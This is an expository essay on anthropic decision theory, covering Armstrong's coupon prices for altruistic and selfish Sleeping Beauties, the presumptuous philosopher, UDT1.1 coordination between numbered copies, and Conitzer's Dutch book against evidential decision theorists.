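Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, try to extend the success of CDT to problems with predictors. They start from Newcomb's problem with a predictor who works by simulation. The agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, so she might give each a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking only box B causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. If she is the real person, taking only box B costs her $1,000. A CDT agent therefore expects to gain 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 more from taking one box than from taking both, and she takes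 one without having committed to it beforehand. This works only if the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. Cooper and colleagues study how far the approach generalises.

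## How the copies' aims change the right decision

The sure-loss bets against Sleeping Beauty rely on the assumption that her selves care about one another. In these bets, a $1 loss at each of two wakings counts as a $2 loss, but if Monday's Beauty doesn't care what happens to Tuesday's, it isn't obvious who has lost the $2. Armstrong builds his *anthropic decision theory* around this point. He sets aside what probability Beauty should give to heads when she wakes, and works out what she should do from her aims, including how she values what happens at her other waking.

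### The price of a coupon

Each time Beauty wakes, she may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? Armstrong assumes that her utility is linear in money. He also assumes that a machine without feelings sells the coupons, so that an altruist doesn't have to consider the seller's profits.

Suppose first that Beauty has a non-indexical aim, such as increasing the number of paperclips, and puts all her money into it. On Sunday she considers a policy of paying £x at every waking. On heads she buys one coupon and the cause loses £x. On tails she buys two, and it gains £(1 − x) twice. The policy value is

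1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3, so she should pay up to £2/3. An altruist who adds up everyone's welfare reaches the same figure, because on tails two people each gain £(1 − x). She doesn't have to be altruistic towards the whole world. She may refuse to let Cinderella have her chocolate bar, provided she doesn't mind whether she or her copy eats it.

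An altruist who averages welfare gets a different answer. If she counts the Monday and Tuesday wakings as two people, each of them gains £(1 − x) on tails, and so their average gain is also £(1 − x). The policy is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

and she should pay no more than £1/2. At a price of 60p, buying is worth 10p to the Beauty who adds and −10p to the Beauty who averages.

We would expect these prices from someone who gave tails a probability of 2/3, as SIA recommends, or 1/2, as SSA does. Armstrong therefore calls the two behaviours "SIA-like" and "SSA-like". But both Beauties use the coin's prior probability of 1/2 and differ only in how they count the second gain on tails.

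The similarity to SSA goes further if the averaging altruist also cares about N people outside the experiment. Her policy now changes the average by −x/(1 + N) on heads and by 2(1 − x)/(2 + N) on tails, and she breaks even at

x = (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N)

That is the probability SSA gives to tails when the reference class includes N outsiders, so the price rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as N grows. Armstrong concludes that the puzzle about whom to include in the reference class closely resembles an old difficulty for average utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise average welfare. It is still strange that people the bet can't affect should change its price, but an average utilitarian has to accept that kind of result whatever she thinks about self-location.

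### Three principles

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles, which he lists in decreasing order of intuitive appeal:

1. *Anthropic diachronic consistency*: an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences.
2. *Irrelevant outside details*: if identical agents in two anthropic problems face identical choices, which lead to consequences of identical utility with identical probabilities, then they will make the same decisions in both problems.
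3. *Irrelevant inside details*: if two situations have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utility for each agent under every possible linked decision, and all the agents know this, then they should make the same decisions in both.

Decisions are "linked" when only some combinations of them are possible. Identical copies can't respond differently to identical offers, so either all of them buy the coupon or none do. If they randomise, they all choose the same probability of buying.

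| Agents | Sleeping Beauty | Incubator |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical or altruistic | diachronic consistency | also outside details |
| Selfish | also inside details | also outside and inside details |

In Sleeping Beauty, diachronic consistency is enough for agents with shared aims, because on Sunday Beauty can bind both her later selves. Armstrong thinks the sure-loss arguments of Briggs and Hitchcock also need diachronic consistency, because the Beauty who bets on Sunday and the Beauty who bets on waking have to act as one person. Even then, he says, the arguments depend on how her different selves value one another.

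Armstrong supports the principle about outside details by imagining a second amnesia drug. Suppose Beauty wakes having also forgotten her life before the experiment, though she keeps her preferences, her knowledge of the set-up and her way of making decisions. While she considers the coupon, someone offers to restore those memories for a fee. It seems she shouldn't pay, because nothing in her past would help her choose.

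Only selfish agents need the principle about inside details, and it is the easiest to reject. A causal decision theorist can object that treating the copies' decisions as linked assumes the evidential view, since one copy's purchase doesn't cause another's. Armstrong answers that any agent, including a CDT agent, would want others and her own future copies to follow the principle. One could therefore regard it as a deal that selfish agents would like everyone to adopt. But even if a CDT agent would welcome such a deal, she has no causal reason to keep her side of it once she has been copied.

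### Whether precommitment has gone

Precommitment is a premise of Armstrong's argument, though in the incubator case the commitment is only hypothetical. In his derivation, Beauty changes her decision procedure on Sunday so that her later selves will pay the right price. In the incubator case nobody exists beforehand to do this, so he imagines an initial Beauty whom the machine copies once or twice, depending on the coin. She would have committed her copies to paying up to £2/3. The people whom the real incubator makes from nothing face the same choice as those copies, so by the principle about outside details they should pay the same price.

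The difficulty with this step is that the principle covers only identical agents. If the imagined Beauty had to rewrite her decision procedure, her copies have a procedure that people made from nothing may lack, and the principle doesn't apply. If she didn't have to rewrite it, because her copies would have paid the right price anyway, her commitment made no difference. Armstrong could reply that a past commitment is an irrelevant outside detail. In one variant of his memory example, someone offers to tell Beauty whether her Sunday self had wanted to constrain her, and he thinks she shouldn't pay for that either. But Parfit's traveller would deny that a past commitment is irrelevant, since he thinks only having bound himself could make him pay.

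In the forum post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, the LessWrong contributor Beluga rejects the hypothetical commitment. Beluga argues that it is meaningless for the people in the incubator to ask what price they should have committed to, because whether they exist depends on the coin. Beluga instead imagines that the part of the machine that makes people is benevolent and can build a maximum price into them. If they all want to maximise the total, this "Benevolent Creator" compares −x on heads with 2(1 − x) on tails, where x is the price, and chooses £2/3. If they all care about the average, it chooses £1/2.

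No agent binds herself in this version. The creator isn't really needed either, because it calculates the policy value, which a UDT agent in the dark room can work out for herself. So for copies with the same information and shared aims, one can drop both the imaginary ancestor and the real one. The copies must still decide to use the prior, and neither Armstrong's ancestor nor Beluga's creator gives someone who thinks she should update a reason to use it instead.

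### Selfish copies who don't know which they are

The creator can't help selfish people, because it has no common aim to adopt. Armstrong's selfish Beauties all think "everything to me!" and therefore disagree about which outcomes are better. While they don't know which copy they are, however, they still have to give the same answer. (Learning which copy one is can change the price, a problem for selfish agents in particular.)

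Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Even a selfish person must care about some later version of herself, or she would have no reason to decide anything. In ordinary life there is only one such version, but duplication can produce several. Armstrong distinguishes two ways to extend selfishness to these cases. A *physically selfish* agent cares about one physically continuous individual. A *psychologically selfish* agent doesn't care about a second copy that exists alongside her, but if a psychologically identical person exists in her place, she cares about that person as herself.

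To show how they differ, Armstrong calls the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. If it lands tails, both exist. The next table shows how much a policy of paying £x is worth to Beauty.

| World | Prior | Adds welfare | Averages welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
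| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Policy value | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The two selfish columns differ only in cases where Snow White exists and Beauty doesn't. Physically selfish Beauty doesn't mind Snow White losing £x, so she ignores these cases, which are half of the heads cases, and gives tails twice the weight of heads. Psychologically selfish Beauty regards Snow White's loss as her own, so she counts every heads case.

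Armstrong then uses the principle about inside details to carry over the earlier prices. The psychologically selfish column matches the averaging column. For the physically selfish agent, the average loss over the two heads worlds is x/2 and the gain on tails is 1 − x. Both are half the amounts for an agent who adds welfare, and halving every utility doesn't change which policy is best.

The halving does matter to people with mixed aims. Someone whose utility is half total welfare and half average welfare pays up to 60p. If a physically selfish aim replaces the total welfare half, she pays only up to about 57p, because that aim also favours a limit of £2/3 but carries less weight against the average.

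Armstrong says it is unclear whether a veil of ignorance like the philosopher John Rawls's, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, can hide from someone whether she exists. One might therefore doubt that Beauty can give any weight to a world where she doesn't exist. This doubt doesn't change the price for physically selfish Beauty, because that world is worth 0 to her whether or not she buys. If she rules it out and updates, heads has a probability of 1/3 and tails 2/3, and she still breaks even at £2/3. (Any other constant in place of 0 would give the same price, as long as her choice doesn't affect who exists.) If psychologically selfish Beauty ruled that world out, however, she would be willing to pay up to £2/3 for a coupon worth only £1/2 by her own values.

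### The gnome's advice

Armstrong originally held that selfish agents should pay up to £1/2, because their gains look just like those of an agent who averages welfare. Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* disputes this. In its argument, a gnome sits in each of the incubator's two cells before the coin toss. On tails both gnomes get a human, while on heads only one does, and neither knows in advance which. As soon as a gnome sees a human, he adopts her aims and advises her about the coupon.

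A given gnome sees a human with probability 1/2 if the coin lands heads and with certainty if it lands tails, so seeing one raises his probability for tails to 2/3. This update is ordinary because the gnome would have existed either way and could have seen an empty cell. He advises a selfish human to pay up to £2/3. She wants exactly what he now wants and knows nothing he doesn't, so Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore his advice.

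Unfortunately the same gnome gives bad advice to altruists. To a human who adds welfare, he recommends any price that makes

1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x)

positive, which means any price below £4/5. He also tells a human who averages welfare to pay up to £2/3. Beluga compares the mistake to the one in Psy-Kosh's problem, and it is the same double count.

A commenter on the post explains when a human should take the gnome's advice. In a quarter of cases, the coin lands heads and the gnome's own cell stays empty. A gnome who cares about the total whether or not his cell is empty counts the other human's loss in those cases, so before the toss he values the policy at 1 − 3x/2. If he cares about the total only when he has a human of his own, he values it at 1 − 5x/4, and £4/5 is the right price for him. An ordinary altruist doesn't share that strange aim, so she shouldn't take his advice. But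 a human who is selfish in the sense that she is indifferent to worlds without her has the same aims as the gnome in every world, and £2/3 is correct.

Armstrong first replied that adding gnomes had changed the problem. He proposed a gnome who adopts the aims of the nearest human when his own cell is empty. This gnome loses £x on heads whether or not his cell is occupied, so his expected gain is £(1/2 − x) and he advises paying only up to £1/2. The commenter objected that such a gnome cares about someone in a world where the selfish human he is advising doesn't exist. Whether that makes him a bad adviser depends on whether the human he advises regards that other person as herself.

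Another of Armstrong's arguments for £1/2 also depends on whether Beauty treats the person who replaces her as herself or as somebody else. He sometimes models selfishness as an even mixture of altruism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and hatred of one's copy. On tails, a hating Beauty's gain is cancelled by her copy's gain, while on heads she loses £x, so the mixture gives a price of £1/2. But if she also counts Snow White's loss as a gain of £x in the heads world where only Snow White exists, her policy has a value of 0 at any price, and the mixture gives £2/3.

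Beluga came to suspect that both answers were coherent. Arguing against the original post, Beluga imagined an egoist who would pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging because the version of him who gains on heads shares his past. The incubator's people have no past to share, so this egoist sees no more reason to identify with whoever might have been in his cell than with the person in the other cell, and he refuses to pay more than £1/2. Armstrong's 2017 paper accordingly gives both prices. He thinks people should work out what counts as the same person from what they value, and that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because selfish agents would have reason to change their definition of it if they could.

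UDT can't be applied to selfish agents until this matter is settled, because it requires a value for every world, including those where the agent doesn't exist. Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a deeper tension between selfishness and updatelessness. An agent whose values have changed in response to its observations could freeze them as they are now, or regard the change as a mistake and return to its earlier values. An agent that returns to the values it had before its first observation is no longer selfish. Dai leaves open whether to freeze selfish values, undo them, or keep an apparently irrational decision theory. Armstrong's table describes selfish agents whose values are already frozen, and includes no argument for freezing them.

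### The presumptuous philosopher

Dai has remarked that UDT generally converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher*, devised as an objection to SIA, somewhat challenges that remark. In Armstrong's version, physicists have two theories that their evidence supports equally. Under one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and under the other, a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher says it is unnecessary. He says that SIA makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more likely, and that he will bet at those odds.

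Armstrong points out that the number of other observers isn't what matters. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would give them equal probability, because only observers with his evidence count. Suppose then that the small universe contains one copy of the philosopher and the large one contains N copies, where N is a trillion trillion. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large. If he adds up the copies' welfare, the policy of buying at £x is worth

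1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × N(1 − x)

and he should pay up to N/(N + 1) pounds, or almost the full £1. He isn't claiming to know what physics has yet to discover, since he still uses a probability of 1/2. He accepts the bet because if he is wrong one philosopher loses, and if he is right a trillion trillion win.

He would keep betting on a large universe even after strong evidence that it is small. Suppose each philosopher runs an experiment that gives the wrong result one time in a million, and it indicates a small universe. If the universe is in fact large, about a million trillion philosophers have seen the same misleading result, and they all win their bets if their policy is to ignore it. As Armstrong says, this is no more counterintuitive than other cases where an agent maximises expected utility with very large stakes and very small probabilities. That won't reassure anyone who finds those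 cases absurd, but it attributes the absurdity to maximising expected utility in such cases rather than to the theory of evidence.

If the philosopher averages welfare, he pays at most £1/2. Armstrong says the selfish philosopher also bets at even odds, but according to his own table this holds only if the selfishness is psychological. A physically selfish philosopher would exist in the small universe with probability only 1/N, so he values the policy at 1/2 × 1/N × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x). He therefore pays up to £N/(N + 1), as the adding altruist does, and so is presumptuous without caring about anyone else.

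In Dai's own version, the experiment costs a dollar. If the physicists skip it and wrongly assume that the universe is large, a power plant based on the wrong theory will blow up and kill someone. The large universe has a trillion times as many copies of the physicists, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Dai compares this ethical trade-off to the question of whether a speck of dust in enough people's eyes could be worse than one person being tortured. Someone who thinks that no number of saved dollars can justify a death should run the experiment, even if she agrees about the probabilities with those who would skip it.

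Armstrong treats the *Doomsday argument* the same way. On SSA, someone is more likely to be born as early as we were if few humans will ever live, which seems to make early extinction more probable than the ordinary evidence suggests. Armstrong replaces this with a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if an event that ensures humanity's survival occurs, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability occurs. Suppose that probability is 1/2, and that 200 billion people will ever live if humanity survives but only 100 billion if it doesn't. An altruist who averages welfare values the unrelated coupon one and a half times as much, because in half the cases where it pays, the population is smaller and £1 raises the average more. She behaves as though she expected extinction, although her probability of survival is still 1/2.

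Both examples support Dai's remark for altruists, who disagree about what to do because they disagree about whether to add or average, and about whether many small gains can outweigh a great harm. The selfish philosophers fit the remark less well, since each cares only about himself and they disagree only about who would count as him in a universe where he might not exist. Dai has not treated the matter as settled, and has gone back and forth between adjusting ethics to fit firm intuitions about evidence and adjusting views about evidence to fit firm ethical intuitions. Dai also lists a third possibility, that ethics and the theory of evidence shouldn't be so closely tied together.

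### What to expect

People who favour that third possibility complain that UDT leaves out the original question. Someone in the incubator may want to know whether she will see a white beard when the lights come on, even if she has nothing to buy and nobody to help. One participant in the forum debates argued that if you went through many experiments in which someone copied you, you would remember getting each result some proportion of the time. The participant concluded that there must be a fact about what proportion to expect, and that it shouldn't depend on your ethics.

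Dai replied that an outside observer can already tell which copies will remember which proportions, and asked what else there was to find out. He also described a series of rounds in which remembered frequencies are a poor guide to action. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a person called A. All three people guess whether they are A, then learn the answer, and each correct guess earns a cake. The experimenter then deletes everyone except A and starts again. A will remember having been A every time. But if everyone guesses "not A", two people are right in each round, so they win twice as many cakes as they would if everyone guessed "A". The other participant objected that deleting observers to change the frequency is cheating. If the deleted people are counted, only a third of the guessers were A. That is a fair objection to using A's memories as the measure, but it leaves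 open who should be counted, which was the original difficulty.

Armstrong finds the same ambiguity in Sleeping Beauty. Over 1,000 runs, a Beauty who always guesses tails will be right at about 1,000 of 1,500 wakings, or two thirds, and in about 500 of the 1,000 runs. Both counts are accurate, and he sees no reason to call only one of them the frequency with which she is right. He also distinguishes "I expect to see" from "I expect someone exactly identical to me to see", and suggests that people have poor intuitions about the difference because their ancestors never faced duplication. This explains why the question is confusing, but it doesn't prove that it has no answer.

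Physically and psychologically selfish Beauties pay different prices for the same coupon, so even selfish bets may not reveal a single right answer to what Beauty should expect for herself. Selfish bets seem the most likely to reveal it because they ignore the welfare of others, and *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* proposes the odds at which a selfish agent should bet on tails as the most sensible translation of the question about probability. Someone who believes there is one right expectation must either show that only one of the two Beauties is truly selfish, or find a way to settle what Beauty should expect without asking what she would pay.

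## Copies with different information and shared aims

Two people just created by the incubator make the same choice because they know the same things. Most copies would differ in some way, even if only in a number someone has given them. They may still want exactly the same outcome, but the difficulty is how each can do her part of a joint plan when the plan may require them to act differently and each has evidence the other lacks.

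### Two numbers and two options

In a 2010 post called *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, Dai described a problem that UDT1 can't reliably solve and changed the theory to fix this. An experimenter copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose option A or option B without communicating. If they choose different options, each gets $10; otherwise neither gets anything. Both copies want to maximize their combined money, so the best result is $20.

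UDT1 has trouble with this problem because it evaluates only the outputs it could give to the input it has received. In McAllister's formal version, UDT1 takes an input X and a possible output Y, and gives each world-history E a probability M(X, Y, E). Copy 1 therefore has to estimate what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose A, and if copy 1 chose B. Updating plays no part in the problem, because there is only one possible world, both copies are in it, and a copy that learns its number rules nothing out.

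Let s be the probability that copy 2 chooses B, supposing that copy 1 chooses A. Option A is then worth $20s. The problem treats the two options alike, so copy 1 has no reason to use a different probability for copy 2 choosing A when it supposes that it chooses B itself. Option B is therefore also worth $20s, and copy 1 has no reason to prefer either option, whatever the value of s. Both are worth nothing if copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will make the same choice, $10 if it thinks the choices are unrelated, and $20 if it is sure that copy 2 will make the opposite choice.

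A fixed rule for breaking the tie doesn't help. If copy 1 takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet, so does copy 2, because it runs the same program. Both choose A and get nothing. If each copy tosses a coin, they choose differently half the time, and the pair averages $10.

A defender of UDT1 could give it a mathematical intuition that happens to work. Copy 1 could be certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 could be equally certain that copy 1 will choose A. Each copy then picks the option the other expects, so both certainties turn out to be true and the copies collect $20 together. But the reverse certainties would be just as true if the copies held them. The mathematical intuition has to work out consequences by some general method, and nothing in the problem would lead such a method to one pair of certainties over the other. Whoever writes in one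 pair by hand is therefore solving the problem for the agent.

### Choosing the whole mapping

UDT1.1 first compares the complete mappings from inputs to outputs, of which there are four here. McAllister points out that this comparison doesn't depend on any input.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The agent first chooses a mapping and only then looks up what that mapping assigns to its own number. It never has to estimate how copy 2 would respond to copy 1's choice, because each row already lists what both copies do.

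One objection is that a copy that knows it is number 1 can no longer choose a mapping, only what number 1 does. One reply is that the copy can choose a mapping as if it hadn't read its number, then use the number to find its own action. It can know its number throughout, as long as the number doesn't affect which mapping it chooses.

Two of the mappings are equally good, so the copies still need to choose the same one. They will if their shared calculation includes a rule for breaking ties. Suppose the rule is to list the mappings in alphabetical order and take the first of the best ones. Both copies then choose "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B". Alphabetical order failed under UDT1 because it gave both copies the same option, but here it gives them the same plan, which assigns them different options.

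This guarantee depends on both copies breaking the tie in the same way and describing the problem in the same terms. If each copy picked one of the two tied mappings by tossing its own coin, they would pick the same one only half the time, and the average payoff would fall back to $10. Now suppose the tie-breaking rule gives number 1 the button on the left, but copy 1 sees A on the left and copy 2 sees B there. Copy 1 presses A. Copy 2 decides that number 1 should press B, so it also presses A, and they get nothing. A more careful UDT1.1 agent would treat the position of the buttons as part of its input and look for a mapping that takes it into account.

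The copies learn nothing about the world from their numbers, yet the numbers are worth $10 to the pair. Without them, both copies would have the same input, so any policy would give both the same probability p of choosing A. They would then choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. So a UDT1.1 agent ignores its number when it chooses the policy, but it would do badly if it also ignored the number when it acted. Copies without numbers could generate them if they were able to exchange messages and toss independent coins. Each could toss a coin ten times and read the results as a binary number, and the copy with the higher number would choose A. They would tie and have to repeat the process with probability 1/1,024.

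LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives another example, in which there is only one agent and a simulation of it serves as the copy. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. The agent should ask for $20 whichever way the coin lands. But a UDT1 agent that has seen heads may treat its answer on tails as a separate matter. If it thinks it would have asked for $20 on tails with probability p, then asking for $20 is worth $20p to it and asking for $10 is worth $10(1 − p), so it asks for $10 whenever p is below 1/3. Expecting to choose badly on tails can therefore make it choose badly on heads, and vice versa.

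UDT1 would solve the coin problem if it assumed that its answers always match, but under that assumption every option is worth nothing to the numbered copies in Dai's problem. An agent that assumed its answers always differ would value the options in Dai's problem equally, at $20, and would expect to win nothing in the coin problem. UDT1 needs to know the right correlation before it can choose, but the correlation depends partly on how it chooses. UDT1.1 avoids this circularity by comparing the pairs of answers directly.

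But UDT1.1 requires a much longer calculation than UDT1. With twenty numbered copies and two options, UDT1 compares two outputs, while UDT1.1 in its simplest form compares 2²⁰ mappings, or a little over a million.

### An earlier self who assigns the roles

If the original agent had known what was coming, it could have made a plan for the numbered copies: "If I turn out to be number 1, I'll choose A, and if I turn out to be number 2, I'll choose B." This resembles precommitment but doesn't need escrow or physical restraint to enforce it. Once copy 1 remembers the plan and expects copy 2 to follow it, even a CDT agent would choose A, because departing from the plan would cost the pair $20. Unlike Parfit's traveller, who needed something to stop him from acting on what he wanted when he reached town, the copies need only a shared memory of the plan, so that they know which of two good plans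 to expect.

The earlier self has one advantage over UDT1.1. It can choose between the tied plans for any reason, or toss a coin, and both copies will remember the result. Copies with no such memory have to reach the same plan separately, so they must rely on a tie-breaking rule already in their program. But the rule works even when nobody expected the copying, and for copies that a machine made from nothing, provided the machine gave them both the same program.

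### White, black and grey rooms

The numbered copies learn nothing about the world, but copies with different evidence usually do learn something about which world is actual. Conitzer (2015) devised a problem of this kind in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone will accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

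In this version Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. Each time she wakes, she learns only the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. He offers nothing in a grey room. The next table shows her gains, with Monday's room named first in each heading. Each of the four columns has a probability of 1/4.

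| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last column. Each of the other three contains exactly one white waking, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. SIA and SSA agree on this, whether SSA's reference class is all her wakings or the minimal one. The probability that Tuesday's room isn't grey is therefore 2/3. A CDT agent counts only the current bet and refuses it, because its expected value is 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2.

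An EDT agent also considers what her choice indicates about the black room. The two colours play exactly the same part in the problem, so if she accepts in white, she very probably accepts in black too. If Tuesday's room isn't grey, she then gains 18 instead of 9. Accepting seems to be worth

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

so she accepts. In a black room she would reason the same way and accept there as well. She also accepts Sunday's bet, since it is worth 1/2 × 22 − 1/2 × 20 = +1. She ends up losing 2 whichever way the coins land.

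The best policy is to take Sunday's bet and refuse all the later ones, for an expected gain of 1. Under the prior, accepting the later bet in rooms of both colours has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. Accepting it only in white rooms, or only in black rooms, has an expected value of −1.5.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. A Beauty in a white room counts what she would win in black rooms, but her evidence has ruled out the one case where accepting in a black room loses, when Monday is black and Tuesday is grey. Under the prior, she sees a white room at some point in three quarters of cases, where accepting gains her 4 on average, and never sees one in the remaining quarter, where accepting loses 24. Her expected gain from accepting is therefore 3/4 × 4 − 1/4 × 24 = −3. Alice made the same mistake when she drew a green marble and left out the cases where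 she would have drawn red.

This result matters because EDT with SSA had escaped Briggs's bets, and Briggs had offered a proof that it always would. Conitzer shows that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. When her information differs, her total winnings in a world are her winnings in rooms of the colour she now sees plus her winnings in the other rooms. If her present choice indicated nothing about the other rooms, the second sum would cancel when she compared accepting with refusing. Here the white and black rooms are distinguishable but alike, so her choice in one is evidence about her choice in the other, and the second sum doesn't cancel.

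An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of her choice in a black one, but Conitzer finds this denial implausible. Someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly should expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless there is reason to think the side matters. One can also stipulate that a neurological examination has shown Beauty that the colour of the room does not affect the part of her brain that makes decisions. The correlation does not have to be perfect either. If r is the probability that her choices in white and black rooms match, accepting beats refusing by 12r − 8, so she accepts whenever r exceeds 2/3.

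The bookmaker's knowledge also matters, because someone better informed than Beauty can take her money without showing that she is irrational. Conitzer gives an example from Hitchcock in which a Beauty who follows SIA buys a fair bet on heads on Sunday, then buys a bet on tails on Monday that costs 20 and pays 30. She loses 5 either way, but only because the bookmaker knows that it is Monday and offers the second bet only then. If she knew he did this, she could infer the day from the offer and would refuse the bet. In the coloured rooms, by contrast, the bookmaker could go through the experiment beside her, with the same drug and the same view of the walls, and she could know his whole strategy in advance and still accept every bet.

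### Bets against groups

This can happen without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account and both want as much in it as possible. White wakes if there is a white room, and Black wakes if there is a black one. Both wake with probability 1/2, only White with probability 1/4, and only Black with probability 1/4. A twin who wakes therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the other being awake. She makes the same calculation as before and values the bet at +4, but together the twins are certain to lose 2.

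Rational people with different aims can end up with an outcome they all dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma. White and Black have the same aim, so it is harder to blame their joint loss on a conflict of interest.

*The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) describes a similar trap for three rational players who aren't copies. Each gets a white or black hat at random in the dark. The chance that the hats aren't all the same colour is 3/4, so 3 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 4 if they aren't. When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own, and at least one player always sees two hats that match. That player now thinks there is a 1/2 chance that her own hat is different, so 2 looks like a fair price for the ticket. If the players share their money, a bookmaker can sell them the ticket for 3 in the dark and buy it back for 2 from someone who sees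 matching hats, so they lose 1 whatever colours the hats are.

The player who sells has made no error about her own hat. But if the hats differ, only she sees a matching pair, while if they are all the same, all three players do, and only one ticket is sold in either case. If the bookmaker chose one of those three at random and approached only her, his approach would be evidence that raised her probability that the hats differ back to 3/4, and she would keep the ticket. Comparing policies also favors keeping the ticket, without this correction, because somebody always sees a matching pair, so a policy of selling when that happens would sell the ticket every time.

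The coloured rooms count against combining updating with counting correlated choices, though Conitzer considers them a serious blow to EDT. If an agent counts correlated choices but keeps her prior, she values the later bet at −3 and refuses it. Even UDT1, which chooses one action at a time, is enough to get this result. If Beauty will refuse in black rooms, accepting in white rooms is worth −1.5. If she will accept in black rooms, accepting in white rooms lowers the total from −1.5 to −3. She should therefore refuse in white rooms either way, without needing to coordinate with her other waking. Conitzer's problem thus shows why updating can do harm even when an agent could choose one action at a time. In Dai's problem, the agent has nothing to update on but may still need to choose a whole policy.

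CDT avoids the loss in the coloured rooms, but it isn't safe in general. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for agents who combine CDT with SIA, in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. According to the paper, the loss arises because CDT lets the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect her decision. Each of the four pairings of CDT or EDT with SIA or SSA now has a series of bets against it: Hitchcock's for CDT with SSA, Briggs's for EDT with SIA, Conitzer's for EDT with SSA, and the 2020 bets for CDT with SIA. An agent who compares whole policies using the prior avoids a sure loss if she has taken all the possible offers into account, since a policy that loses in every world has a negative value and refusing everything is worth 0.

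### Copies that have diverged

Everything so far assumes that the copies run the same procedure. They can still do so after different experiences, because UDT counts an agent's entire memory as part of its input. Two copies that have lived apart for ten years may differ only in their input, as the numbered copies do, though that input is much longer. But if those years have altered one copy's prior, utility function or way of reasoning, it has become a different agent and may calculate a different mapping. With a computer program, one can at least ask whether a change is in the data or the code, but it is much less clear how to separate a person's memories from her way of thinking.

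Armstrong extends his anthropic decision theory to non-identical agents using what he calls a *linking*, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. Examples are "we will both make the same choice" and "we will make opposite choices". A linking is *self-confirming* if both agents' belief in it leads them to decisions that make it true.

If the twins in the prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will make the same choice, each compares $1,000,000 for joint cooperation with $1,000 for joint defection, so both cooperate and the belief is true. If they instead believe that they will make opposite choices, each compares $1,001,000 for defecting alone with nothing for cooperating alone. Both then defect, which makes the belief false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory looks for self-confirming linkings and adopts them with any agent that would do the same. It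 then maximises expected utility using the prior, assuming those linkings hold.

Armstrong reuses the coupon that pays £1 if the coin lands tails, for which copies devoted to a single cause should pay up to £2/3. Each copy now also has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, and if she likes it, the coupon is worth an extra 5p to her. She gets nothing from the other copy's enjoyment. Armstrong claims that the following linking is always self-confirming: at any price below £2/3 or above £(2/3 + 0.05), both copies will make the same decision.

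At 60p, a copy who believes the linking values a joint purchase at 1 − 3/2 × 0.60 = 10p, or more if she likes the colour. Both kinds of copy therefore buy, as the linking requires. A copy who thought her decision was unconnected to the other's would value her own purchase at 1/2 − 0.60 = −10p, or −5p if she liked the colour, and wouldn't buy. So the linking is worth having even though the copies' tastes differ. At 75p, both kinds refuse whether or not they believe in a linking.

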